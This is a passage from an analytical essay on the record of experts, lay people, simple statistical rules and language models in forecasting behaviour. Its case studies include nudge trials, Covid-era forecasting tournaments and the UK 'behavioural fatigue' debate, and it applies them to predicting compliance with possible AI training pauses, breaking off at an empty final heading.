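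The study did not test a simple forecasting rule, but it contains the data needed to make one. In a similar survey in 2019, 78% of people who received no information wanted higher spending. The last column below shows how accurate a forecast of 78% for all three groups would have been.

| Group | Actual support | Professors' forecast | Public's forecast | 2019 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% | 78% |
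| Told the current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% | 78% |
| Could click to find out | 72% | 53% | 40% | 78% |
| Average error (points) | | 13.7 | 26.7 | 8.7 |

The professors' average error was half the public's, but using the 2019 figure as the forecast was more accurate still. Experts can therefore forecast far better than lay people and still do worse than a simple rule. Grewenig and colleagues, who compared experts with the public, and Bowen, who compared experts with rules, were both right about which forecast better.

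People make little use of an earlier result even when they are told it. Grewenig and colleagues told another 1,019 members of the public about the 2019 result, and this raised their average forecast for the first group only from 47% to 53%. When asked how they made their forecasts, 57% of non-experts described intuition or a gut feeling, whereas professors more often reasoned from assumptions or drew on what they knew. Specialists did no better than their colleagues, as in the key-pressing study. Education economists gave nearly the same forecasts as other professors.

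The 2019 figure leaves out how well the professors predicted changes in support. They expected that telling people the current spending would lower support by 16 points, and it fell by 18. They expected the option to click to lower it by 12 points, and it fell by 5. Their average error for these changes was 4.5 points, while predicting no effect would have given an average error of 11.5. Predicting no effect was more accurate in Bowen's studies because most nudges do very little, but it is less accurate when an intervention has a large effect.

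The best forecast would have subtracted the changes that the professors expected from the 2019 figure. This gives 78%, 62% and 66% for the three groups, with an average error of 3.3 points. It is only one example, calculated after the results were known, and it concerns opinions about spending, not behaviour. But combining the two sources makes sense, because past data usually show how common something is more reliably than an expert's intuition, while experts may be able to predict how a new measure will change it.

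### The largest record of forecasts

The individual studies could be unrepresentative, because the researchers chose which experiments to ask about. The broadest evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results before the results are known. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the field of the study again made no difference.

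Forecasters who were more confident were less accurate, though earlier results had been mixed. In the key-pressing study, more confident students and online workers were more accurate, while confidence made no difference among the German professors. A government therefore has little reason to prefer the expert who sounds most certain that companies will, or will not, obey a ban. A record of past accuracy is more useful. DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of consistently good forecasters and recommend giving such people more weight and shrinking forecasts to allow for the usual overestimate.

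In the nudge-unit trials, dividing every forecast by three would have removed nearly all of the average bias. Someone who knows the results of many earlier nudges could make roughly that correction in advance, but there are no earlier AI bans from which to estimate a correction for forecasts of compliance.

The range of the response scale can also shift experts' forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, asked 106 people, mostly researchers and PhD students, to predict the results of three field experiments in Africa. Some answered on a slider from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations, and others on one from −1 to 1. The average forecast was 0.12 on the narrow scale and 0.21 on the wide one, even though only one person on the narrow scale chose its maximum. Changing the slider's range could also noticeably change experts' forecasts of compliance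 with an AI pause. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a precise average, but a precise average can still be wrong if the forecasters share the same bias.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models might replace panels of experts, which are slow to assemble. One method is to have a model play the participants. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked it to answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without each treatment, and took the difference in its answers as the predicted effect. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. *Nature* published a later version, Ashokkumar,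 Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, with data from 119,330 participants.

Additional training on real answers improves such simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on the responses of about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its simulated answers matched the spread of human answers 13% better than those of GPT-4o, a much larger model. This does not necessarily make it better at predicting the effect of an intervention, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues in its title. A model could reproduce the usual mix of opinions about a policy almost perfectly and still be wrong about how a warning letter would change them.

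A more direct method is to show a model the plan of an experiment and ask it to predict the result. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this with recent models, using studies whose results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff so that the models could not remember the answers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, which is less than three percentage points for something that half of all people do.

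Most effects in such studies are small, so even simple rules produce small errors. GPT-6 Astra did better, with an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the ranges did.

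Language models have thus beaten the no-effect rule, which behavioural scientists failed to do in Bowen's studies, although the experiments were different. In the gym study, the true effects were so close to zero that hardly any forecaster could have beaten that rule. Vivalt compared the models with rules, not with human experts, so it is uncertain how much more accurate they are than a good panel, if at all. The earlier comparison with GPT-4 suggests that they are at least as accurate, and models have improved a great deal since.

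They have made few forecasts about prohibitions, however. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt collected, 37 were randomised experiments. The other two examined bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits, and they supplied at most 52 of the 1,459 questions in the main analysis. The models also tended to do better when researchers had described their plans at greater length. A description of an AI ban that has not yet passed would leave out much of what matters, such as how many inspectors it will have and whether China will join.

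### From small incentives to prohibitions

Limits on ordinary users are the AI restrictions that most resemble these experiments. An age limit on companion chatbots, for example, would affect millions of people who decide more or less separately and have fairly little at stake. A government could test different designs on random samples before choosing one, and a panel of 30 forecasters, or a language model, could probably help it pick the better design. Researchers have also begun to collect forecasts of compliance with actual laws. In one project on the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers asked for predictions of how many businesses in Kampala fail to comply with tax rules.

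A halt to large training runs would be very different from anything tested in these experiments. The workers who pressed keys had volunteered for the job, and the gym's customers had already paid to exercise. None of them had a reason to hide what they were doing, hire lawyers or move abroad. A frontier developer might have billions of dollars at stake, and its directors might face prison. Experts who misjudge what people will do for a few cents could conceivably be better at predicting responses to very strong incentives, which leave less room for personality and mood. None of the experiments used incentives nearly that strong, so their results can't show whether this is true.

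Average behaviour is also easier to predict in a large group. Each version of the key-pressing task had about 550 workers, so individual quirks largely cancelled out. Suppose a forecaster knows that each party bound by a rule has an independent 80% chance of obeying it. With 550 parties, the share that obeys will typically be within about two percentage points of 80%, but with 12 developers it will typically be off by about 12 points through chance alone. Participants in these experiments also mostly acted without knowing what the others were doing, so the results provide little evidence about compliance that depends on whether others comply.

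Experts usually overestimated the power of particular interventions and psychological effects, which could lead them to predict either too much or too little compliance with an AI ban. Those who put too much faith in persuasion might expect a voluntary code to work when it would not, while those who exaggerate how quickly people lose patience would expect too little compliance with a long pause. Predicting no effect, the rule that beat the experts, is not a good substitute for their forecasts. It would mean predicting that every developer will carry on as before, but a law with prison terms and control over the supply of chips would probably change the behaviour of at least some of them.

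The key-pressing task also lasted only ten minutes and the gym programmes four weeks, while some of the proposed bans have no end date. A forecaster would have to predict how society changes during a ban, as well as how people respond to it. Forecasting tournaments on real social trends test the ability to predict such changes more directly than any experiment with a control group.

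## How well social scientists forecast real changes in society

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) asked researchers to predict how American society would change during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Two tournaments

Teams of social, behavioural and data scientists chose which of 12 monthly measures of American society to forecast. These covered life satisfaction and mood (estimated from Twitter posts), support for each main party, political polarisation, prejudice against Black and Asian Americans, and stereotypes about women and careers. The organisers gave each team 39 months of past figures, ending in March 2020, and asked for a forecast for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The teams, 86 in total, submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later the organisers released the newest figures and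 ran a second tournament on the remaining six months, in which 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

The benchmarks were three simple statistical methods: the past average, a straight line through past figures, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen before. The scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 trends in the first tournament and on five in the second. Their errors in forecasting polarisation in the second tournament were about twice as large as the straight line's.

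Beating all three methods is a strict test, because nobody knows beforehand which of them will do best. The scientists tended to do worse than the average of the three in the first tournament and better in the second, when the simple methods' errors were about 1.4 times as large as theirs. So the scientists had some skill once they had seen half a year of pandemic data. But even the five best forecasts of each trend, which the organisers could identify only afterwards, were less accurate than a straight-line projection about half the time.

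The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the American public, who were about as accurate overall as the scientists. The scientists did better on four trends, though the evidence for a real difference was strong only for life satisfaction.

### What the more accurate teams did

In the first tournament, 42% of the forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone, and these were no better than the public's. Forecasts that used past data were better. Simple statistical models beat complicated ones, and modelling the course of the pandemic or considering how events might have gone differently did not significantly improve accuracy. Teams did better if they combined several disciplines, had entered a forecasting tournament before, or had a member who had published on the topic. Such expertise had made no difference in forecasts of experiments, and here the advantage was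 slight. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. All the differences between teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than which trend a team was forecasting.

A government planning to limit teenagers' use of chatbots could follow this advice, because companies hold years of usage records that a simple model could extrapolate. There is no monthly data on compliance with a ban on large training runs, so advisers to a government planning one would have to rely on theory and intuition, like the teams that did no better than the public.

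### Psychologists' predictions, and the public's trust in them

Experts who talk to journalists often lack the data and time to think that the tournament teams had. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues collected 719 statements about the pandemic that 213 psychologists made in the press in spring 2020 (*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, 2023). More than a quarter of the statements were outside the speaker's field. Nearly half came with no justification, and only about a fifth of the justifications referred to research.

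To test the accuracy of such judgements, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, to predict how American society would change. They then compared the predictions with national surveys and official statistics. The table gives the share of scientists who correctly predicted whether each measure would rise or fall.

| Measure | Right after 6 months | Right after 12 months |
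|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarisation | 73% | no data |
| Trust in other people | 61% | no data |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditional values | 50% | no data |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | no data |
| Individualism | 35% | no data |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | no data |
| Birth rate | no data | 54% |

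The average scientist was right 50.5% of the time at six months, about the same as a coin toss, and 35.1% of the time at twelve. The twelve-month figure covers only five measures, so large misses on depression and loneliness lower it considerably. A majority vote of the scientists would have been right on five of the ten six-month questions, wrong on four and tied on one. The scientists did no better than 394 members of the public, and no better within their own specialities than outside them. Scientists and the public both tended to expect worse outcomes than occurred. If experts are similarly pessimistic about AI rules, they may predict more cheating than would occur.

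Hutcherson and colleagues tested whether the forecasts failed because nobody could have foreseen that summer's events. In the autumn, they asked 270 scientists how the same measures had changed over the previous six months. Hindsight should have corrected errors caused by surprising events, but the scientists were right only 51.9% of the time. The result also counts against the idea that the forecasts failed because the warnings prompted governments to act. If they had, scientists looking back should have noticed that depression and life satisfaction had turned out better than feared, but their judgements on these subjects were generally more extreme than the original forecasts. During an AI pause, experts might likewise misjudge how many companies were complying at the time, unless someone was measuring it.

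The public expects much more of psychologists. In March 2021, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 203 Americans to rate ten groups, including economists, historians, doctors and politicians, on how well each could predict the pandemic's effects on matters such as loneliness and violence. Psychologists ranked near the top, and politicians ranked below the average American. Respondents also preferred psychologists' policy recommendations to those of every group except public health scientists. The sample was small and came from an online panel, but the results suggest that a psychologist who says people will never accept a restriction could influence the debate far more than the profession's forecasting record justifies.

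### Why the April 2020 advice fared better

Behavioural scientists did much better on another test. In April 2020, 42 academics published advice to governments that contained 19 claims about behaviour in a pandemic. Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2023), in *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*, had 72 reviewers compare these claims with 747 later articles. The reviewers found support for 16 claims, which is 84% of all 19 and 89% of the 18 that had been tested. None of the evidence consistently pointed in the opposite direction. The two tested claims without support were that messages are persuasive when they stress benefits to the recipient and when they stress protecting others.

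These scientists could succeed where others had done no better than chance because their predictions were easier to get right. One claim was that trusted local figures "can be effective" at spreading health messages, which is true if such figures help at all in at least some places. A numerical forecast can fail in many more ways. For example, a forecast that 70% of people will wear masks in November is wrong if the figure turns out to be 50% or 90%.

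But the absence of numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the psychologists in the table only had to choose between a rise and a fall. Most of the April claims were also about a single influence, whereas a forecast of a trend has to combine all the influences on it. A psychologist might know that isolation makes people lonely and still be wrong to predict more loneliness in 2020, if people phoned their families more often. Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that psychologists may be good at predicting how behaviour would respond to a specific policy but lack models of how a whole society reacts to a crisis.

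A claim about the direction of an effect can therefore be correct but of little use for planning. The reviewers judged the effect to be small for ten of the 16 supported claims. Suppose experts say that companies will be more likely to obey an AI pause if both American parties support it. They would be right whether bipartisan support raised compliance from 60% to 62% or from 60% to 95%, but a government that needs at least 90% compliance would have to know which to expect.

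The 89% is also generous. For 13 of the 18 tested claims, the evidence came only from surveys or limited laboratory settings, which often measured people's intentions rather than their actions. Some of the original authors served as reviewers, although an independent team reached the same verdicts. Ruggeri and colleagues also did not compare the claims with a simple benchmark, such as the guesses of ordinary people, many of whom might also have said that trusted leaders help. Afterwards they reworded most of the claims to fit the evidence, and now advise researchers to make testable claims.

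The paper they chose was also unusually cautious, as Collins (2023) argued in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who helped write both the April paper and the review, published an article on 29 February 2020 saying that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". Four weeks later he argued that nobody could be too careful. Collins thinks a fair verdict on behavioural science would have to consider articles like the February one, as well as the advice of government behavioural teams.

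### Political experts and trained forecasters

Earlier research on political forecasting had given grounds for doubt. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a long study of political experts, which Hutcherson and colleagues cite as evidence that experts are rarely more accurate than simple statistical models. His later work was more encouraging. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a four-year tournament in which five university-based teams forecast hundreds of events. One question, cited in *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, was whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before a certain date.

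Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the first two rounds by training its forecasters and tracking their skill, according to *Compromising improves forecasting*. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that the team's members were also exceptionally well calibrated, meaning that when they gave events a 70% chance, about 70% of those events happened. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy depended most on what forecasters did, such as how often they revised a forecast and how long they thought about each question. The project's best performers became known as superforecasters.

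Skilled forecasters still have trouble beating simple rules. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individually they were less accurate than two rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, though it did not beat the trend rule.

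Some of the superforecasters' and specialists' largest errors were underestimates of AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress would also overestimate how long developers will obey a ban merely because they lack the means to break it.

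AI systems are now about as good at these tournaments as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. But in a direct contest that Wilson (2026) described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A government could therefore quickly get a forecast almost as good as the best available, and revise it every day.

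### Was the pandemic an unfair test?

The Forecasting Collaborative accepts that social scientists might do better in a calmer year. Theories developed in fairly stable decades might fail in a once-in-a-century crisis but work well in normal times. However, the 2022 tournament covered calmer years and had much the same result. The Collaborative had also deliberately chosen subjects on which theories made predictions about disease or isolation, so those theories should have helped to explain this crisis. And the simple methods were used to forecast the same year from past figures alone.

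The test is a reasonable one for forecasts about drastic AI restrictions, which would also be a break with the past, even if it was unfair to social science in general. The teams' first forecasts mostly started close to the last figures from before the pandemic, but many of the trends then jumped and later began to return to their earlier levels. The average error was 3.2 times the usual month-to-month change in the past data over the first six months and 2.6 times over the next six, although forecasters normally expect the near future to be easier to predict. If an AI ban had a similar effect, compliance in its first months could be a poor guide to where it would settle.

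Recent data improved the forecasts more than practice did. Teams that entered both tournaments cut their error for the same winter months by about a fifth once they had data from the start of the pandemic. Newcomers who received that data in the autumn did just as well as teams that had been forecasting since the spring and had seen their own mistakes. Regulators who measured compliance from the first day of a pause could probably improve their forecasts within months, though their data would miss secret breaches.

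An AI restriction would be easier to forecast than the pandemic in some ways. Governments would choose its starting date, and forecasters could read the law and ask how many inspectors would enforce it. People can also answer narrow questions fairly well during a crisis. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, Davies and Ferris (2022) asked English public health trainees for the probability of particular Covid-19 events. Most of them beat the benchmark, although only 17 people took part in the first round and nine in the second. On the forecasting website Metaculus, practised amateurs seem to have outperformed infectious disease specialists on several questions about the pandemic, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* A question such as "Will any company report a breach by June?" is more like those questions than like a forecast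 of how a nation's mood will change over a year.

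## The behavioural-fatigue controversy of 2020

In March 2020 the British government had to decide how soon to restrict contact between people. Its most senior scientific advisers warned that people would tire of restrictions and stop obeying them, so the measures should not begin too early. This prediction, which became known as behavioural fatigue, can be tested unusually well because the government did impose a lockdown and several research teams measured how well people obeyed.

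### What officials said in March

On 9 March, the day Italy went into lockdown, Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, argued at a press conference that it was too soon for Britain to do the same. He said there was a risk that "if we go too early, people will understandably get fatigued" (Harvey, 2020, *Behavioral Fatigue*). *Considering the Role of Behavioural Fatigue in the COVID-19 Lockdown Debates* (Khanal, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller quotation, in which Whitty added that the government would have to continue any measures through the peak of the epidemic.

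Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, made the same case on 12 March. He said that if the government told people too early to stay at home, they would get fed up just when it most needed them to stay there. An opinion column in The Irish Times reported that the government expected even limited measures to break down from fatigue within three weeks. But in the remarks Harvey quotes, neither adviser said how many people would stop obeying, or when.

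The argument for waiting is that restrictions are most valuable when infections are near their peak, and people will put up with them for only so long. If a government starts early, people will stop complying as the peak arrives.

Behavioural fatigue justifies delaying restrictions only if compliance falls the longer the measures last, and falls steeply enough that starting a week or two earlier would leave many more people disobeying at the peak. The timing and height of the peak must also be roughly the same whatever the government does, although the purpose of early restrictions was to change them.

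Fatigue was one of two arguments against suppressing the virus altogether. The other, according to Harvey, was that about 60% of the population would have to become infected before immunity slowed the spread. That argument became untenable when modelling indicated that such a policy would kill about 250,000 people and overwhelm the health service. The government did not have to settle the dispute about fatigue before it changed course on 16 March, when it advised people to avoid social contact. It ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

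### Where the idea came from

Britain's committee for questions of this kind was SPI-B, the behavioural sub-group of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives the government scientific advice in a crisis. SPI-B gave SAGE independent advice from social and behavioural scientists. James Rubin, a professor of psychology who chaired SPI-B, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had first joined SAGE because he was the behavioural scientist on an existing committee about respiratory viruses.

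Harvey reports that members of both SAGE and SPI-B denied that the idea of behavioural fatigue came from them. Robert West, a member of SPI-B, said that the concept "doesn't exist" in behavioural science (Wood, 2020, *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*). But SAGE did discuss something very similar. According to its minutes for 13 March, there was some evidence that people find quarantine harder to comply with the longer it lasts, which SAGE described as "not strong" although "the effect is intuitive." SAGE had no comparable evidence for social distancing, only "experience" that challenging behaviour is harder to keep up over a long period than a short one.

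This description of the weak evidence was fair, but SAGE agreed it four days after Whitty had used the idea in public, and the press conferences left out how weak the evidence was. Whitty spoke only of a risk, though, which is more cautious than many later accounts suggest.

The origin of the idea is still uncertain. Harvey read an interview with David Halpern, who led the Behavioural Insights Team (the "nudge unit"), as strongly implying that the idea came from him. The team later denied this and said the idea had not come from SPI-B either. A senior government source then told a newspaper that Whitty was the main advocate, partly because he had seen patients fail to finish prescribed medicines. A Downing Street spokesperson, replying for Whitty, confirmed that he had worried about the timing of measures and said SAGE had agreed on the need for a balance.

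If the idea of behavioural fatigue came from a comparison with medicines, it had a poor basis. Harvey notes that patients miss doses for many reasons, such as forgetting, not realising that they still need the drug once their symptoms have gone, or never having had the treatment properly explained. He found no evidence that they stop because the treatment fatigues them.

### The open letter

By 16 March, 681 British behavioural scientists had signed the *Open letter to the UK Government regarding COVID-19*. They wrote that they were "not convinced that enough is known" about behavioural fatigue, or about whether it applied to such exceptional circumstances. They asked the government to publish adequate evidence if fatigue was a key reason for the delay, and otherwise to reconsider. According to LSE's *separating behavioural science from the herd* (2020), the objectors included many members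 of the government's own advisory committees.

The signatories also forecast that people would take up even simple measures such as handwashing more readily if the situation seemed more urgent, and they thought "carrying on as normal" undercut that urgency. Like the government's advisers, they gave no numbers. Some signatories explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Why a Group of Behavioural Scientists Penned an Open Letter* that they had little to argue against, because officials had described their own theory mostly in interviews.

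Their description of fatigue included the possibility that people might go back to their old habits partly because the restrictions were working, since fewer infections would make the danger seem smaller. A successful AI pause would have the same problem. If it prevented a disaster, the public and the companies would see only the pause's drawbacks, and some might conclude that the danger had never been real.

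Harvey, who had signed the letter, says the government produced no evidence in reply, so he looked for some himself. He defined behavioural fatigue narrowly, as a mechanism that builds up with use and fades with rest, like tiredness in a muscle. His definition excludes people who stop complying because they miss their friends or think the risk has fallen.

The best evidence he found for a decline came from Hong Kong's 2009 influenza outbreak. Thirteen surveys between April and November recorded less social distancing over time but fairly steady use of hygiene measures such as masks. People had also become less worried about infection, which could explain the drop in distancing without any fatigue. By contrast, in a small Canadian study of the 2003 SARS outbreak, some of the 21 people interviewed had stayed in quarantine after their release date.

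Research on natural disasters offers another possible precedent for behavioural fatigue. People who have evacuated several times for hurricanes or wildfires that never arrived are less willing to leave the next time. But they may have stopped trusting the warnings rather than grown tired of evacuating. Staying at home during an epidemic also differs from evacuating because it reduces the threat itself, by preventing infections.

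Harvey seems right that this evidence was too weak to guide policy. But his further claim that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon" does not follow. His review had found very few relevant studies, and a lack of good evidence in April 2020 could not show what people would do over the following year.

### How well people obeyed the lockdown

Most British people obeyed the lockdown for far longer than three weeks. Pagel reports in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that "majority compliance", meaning keeping most of the rules, was 97% in the first lockdown and stayed above 80% until the rules ended. The figures come from a large British study led by Daisy Fancourt and rely on self-reports, which may overstate compliance. Majority compliance could also include regular breaches, such as visiting a friend every week.

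Another analysis, *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines*, followed 50,000 British adults over the first 11 months of the pandemic. It found that average compliance fell only slightly between the first lockdown and the middle of autumn 2020, then returned to similarly high levels in the second wave that winter. The most common pattern was consistently high compliance. A minority became much less compliant after the first wave and did not fully recover. They tended to take more risks, be in better physical health and have less empathy.

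An official who looked only at average compliance would have missed the minority who had largely given up. In an epidemic, such a lapse may be tolerable, because transmission depends on how many contacts the whole population has. It would be more worrying under an AI ban that a single defector could defeat.

Khanal and colleagues examined the first weeks more closely, using daily YouGov polls over 30 days from 1 April 2020. The 17,962 respondents said how far they had stopped seeing friends and family, going to work and using public transport. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average answer began just under 4 and fell by 0.001 a day, or about 0.03 points over the month. Worry about the virus fell faster, by 0.007 a day on a five-point scale.

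The survey left out nearly two-thirds of the original respondents, mostly because they had never done one of the four activities and so had nothing to stop. Those who remained had more to give up than the average person, and even they hardly changed during the month.

Khanal and colleagues also tested whether one day's answers helped to predict the next day's. Of the conditions in the COM-B model, capability helped to predict behaviour, while motivation did not. They measured capability by how well people thought they understood distancing and how to limit their risks, and motivation by worry. They conclude that governments could have supported compliance with better information instead of treating fatigue as inevitable, but 30 daily averages are weak evidence for that. The statistic they report for the link between capability and behaviour is also negative, which, taken at face value, would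 mean that people complied slightly less after days when they felt better informed.

Their example from August 2020, when the government subsidised restaurant meals, is a better argument that fatigue is not inevitable. More people ate out during the scheme and fewer did after it ended, although the threat from the virus had changed little between July and August. It would therefore have been wrong to attribute the August rise in eating out to fatigue.

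### What the forecast got right

Some protective behaviour did decline in many countries. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence, combining 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile-phone data from 124. The analysis adjusted for how strict each country's rules were, so that relaxed rules would not look like disobedience. The table compares later behaviour with behaviour in the first 30 days of restrictions.

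| Behaviour | Change after 5 to 6 months | Change after 7 to 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Physical distancing declined over the months, then partly recovered. Mask-wearing followed a completely different course, so a single forecast about "compliance" would have been wrong for one of the two behaviours. Petherick and colleagues suggest that wearing a mask is a small burden and becomes a habit, whereas the burden of staying away from other people builds up. Distancing declined less in countries where people trusted one another more, but age, gender and occupation made little difference.

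Other studies support the forecast. Franzen and Wöhner (2021), in *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 400 young adults at a Swiss university and found that acceptance of the rules and compliance with them fell substantially between the first and second lockdowns. A student's compliance depended largely on whether others seemed to comply, as a threshold model would predict. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which the length of a lockdown reduced public acceptance more than its extent did. It also cites surveys in five British, American and Australian cities that found falling adherence to masks and other measures.

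Researchers have built a scale to measure pandemic fatigue, which they define as a gradually growing weariness with the recommended behaviours and a loss of motivation to follow them. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found, in data from 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, that those with more fatigue reported following the advice less. In an experiment with another 1,584 people, making them feel less motivated reduced their intention to comply. This is evidence against West's claim that no such fatigue exists, though the experiment measured intentions, not later behaviour.

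The two sides partly meant different things by "fatigue". Harvey thought fatigue should fade with rest, so if people obeyed a reintroduced rule less than an uninterrupted one, that would be clear evidence against fatigue. The Swiss students had a break between lockdowns and then complied less. Franzen and Wöhner call this considerable fatigue, but it would tend to count against fatigue in Harvey's sense. British compliance recovered that winter, which fits his muscle analogy better but also fits the simpler explanation that rising deaths frightened people.

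For a government choosing when to start restrictions, the speed of the decline matters more than its cause, and the data allow a rough estimate of that speed. If compliance depends on how long restrictions have lasted, starting a week earlier puts people one week further into the decline on any given day. At the rate in Khanal and colleagues' data, that would lower compliance by 0.007 points on a four-point scale. The international decline in avoiding gatherings was steeper, at 0.68 points over about 150 days, but an extra week at that rate would still lower compliance by only about 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

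An epidemic that doubles every four days grows to 3.4 times its size in a week. Delaying lockdown to preserve compliance therefore made sense only if people would have tired of an earlier lockdown many times faster than they tired of the actual one. They might have tired somewhat faster, because fewer people had died by 16 March and the rules would have seemed less necessary, but no survey can show how much faster. The advisers had no evidence that the difference would have been large enough to justify waiting.

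### Why self-isolation was different

People followed another set of rules much less closely. Anyone with Covid-19 symptoms was supposed to isolate at home, request a test and, if it was positive, share the names of recent contacts. Smith, Potts and colleagues analysed 74,697 responses to 37 surveys between 2 March 2020 and 27 January 2021 in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (2021). The researchers included Rubin and Susan Michie, who belonged to SPI-B and helped to create COM-B.

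Smith and colleagues found that across the whole period, only 42.5% of people with symptoms fully isolated, after an adjustment for duration. Only 18% requested a test, and barely half of all respondents could identify the main symptoms. Yet 79% said they would share details of their contacts.

The rate of full self-isolation was lower than the 97% compliance in lockdown partly because the two figures used different definitions. The 97% counted people who kept most of the rules, while full self-isolation meant not leaving home at all, so one trip for milk was a breach. A forecaster who predicted "compliance" without saying which measure they meant could be 50 percentage points out and still claim to have been right.

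The rest of the gap seems to be mostly due to people lacking the means to comply. Those who broke isolation were more often men, younger people, parents of young children and people of lower socioeconomic grade, according to Hospital Healthcare. An earlier analysis of 21 of the surveys found that people's view of how risky the virus was made no difference, according to Johns Hopkins' *Adherence to the test, trace and isolate system*. Somebody who loses wages by staying at home, or has nobody to take a child to school, may believe in the rule and still go out.

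Lockdown removed many of these difficulties for everyone at once. Workplaces and shops closed, so people had less reason to go out, and employers could hardly object to absences the government had ordered. When the economy reopened, a person with a cough had to stay at home while colleagues went to work. In COM-B terms, lockdown took away the opportunity to break the rules, but people who were self-isolating still had that opportunity and often lost the means to comply.

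Fatigue is a poor explanation for the self-isolation figures. The gap between what people intended and what they did was already large in March 2020 and stayed about the same until August. Compliance then improved, and 51.8% fully isolated in the last survey, even though people had had ten months to grow tired. Spanish data suggest that money became more important over time. *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 20,054 people in which psychological strain was the best predictor of compliance in spring 2020, but economic hardship mattered more by September.

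Smith and colleagues argued for practical and financial support, and Rubin repeated the point in King's College London's *support needed to adhere to test trace and isolate*. SAGE had also advised that money would increase adherence. Pagel reports that Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, refused to provide adequate payments because he thought people would abuse them. This was another forecast of behaviour that the government acted on without testing. It could have tested the forecast by paying people in a few randomly chosen districts and counting the false claims.

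An AI restriction could resemble either lockdown or self-isolation. A rule that made every developer stop large training runs on the same day would be closer to lockdown, because none would lose customers to another. An order to a single company whose model had failed a safety test would be more like self-isolation, because its rivals would keep working and its investors would keep asking when it could resume. Industry-wide compliance with a general halt would therefore be weak evidence that a single company would obey such an order.

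### What the Inquiry found

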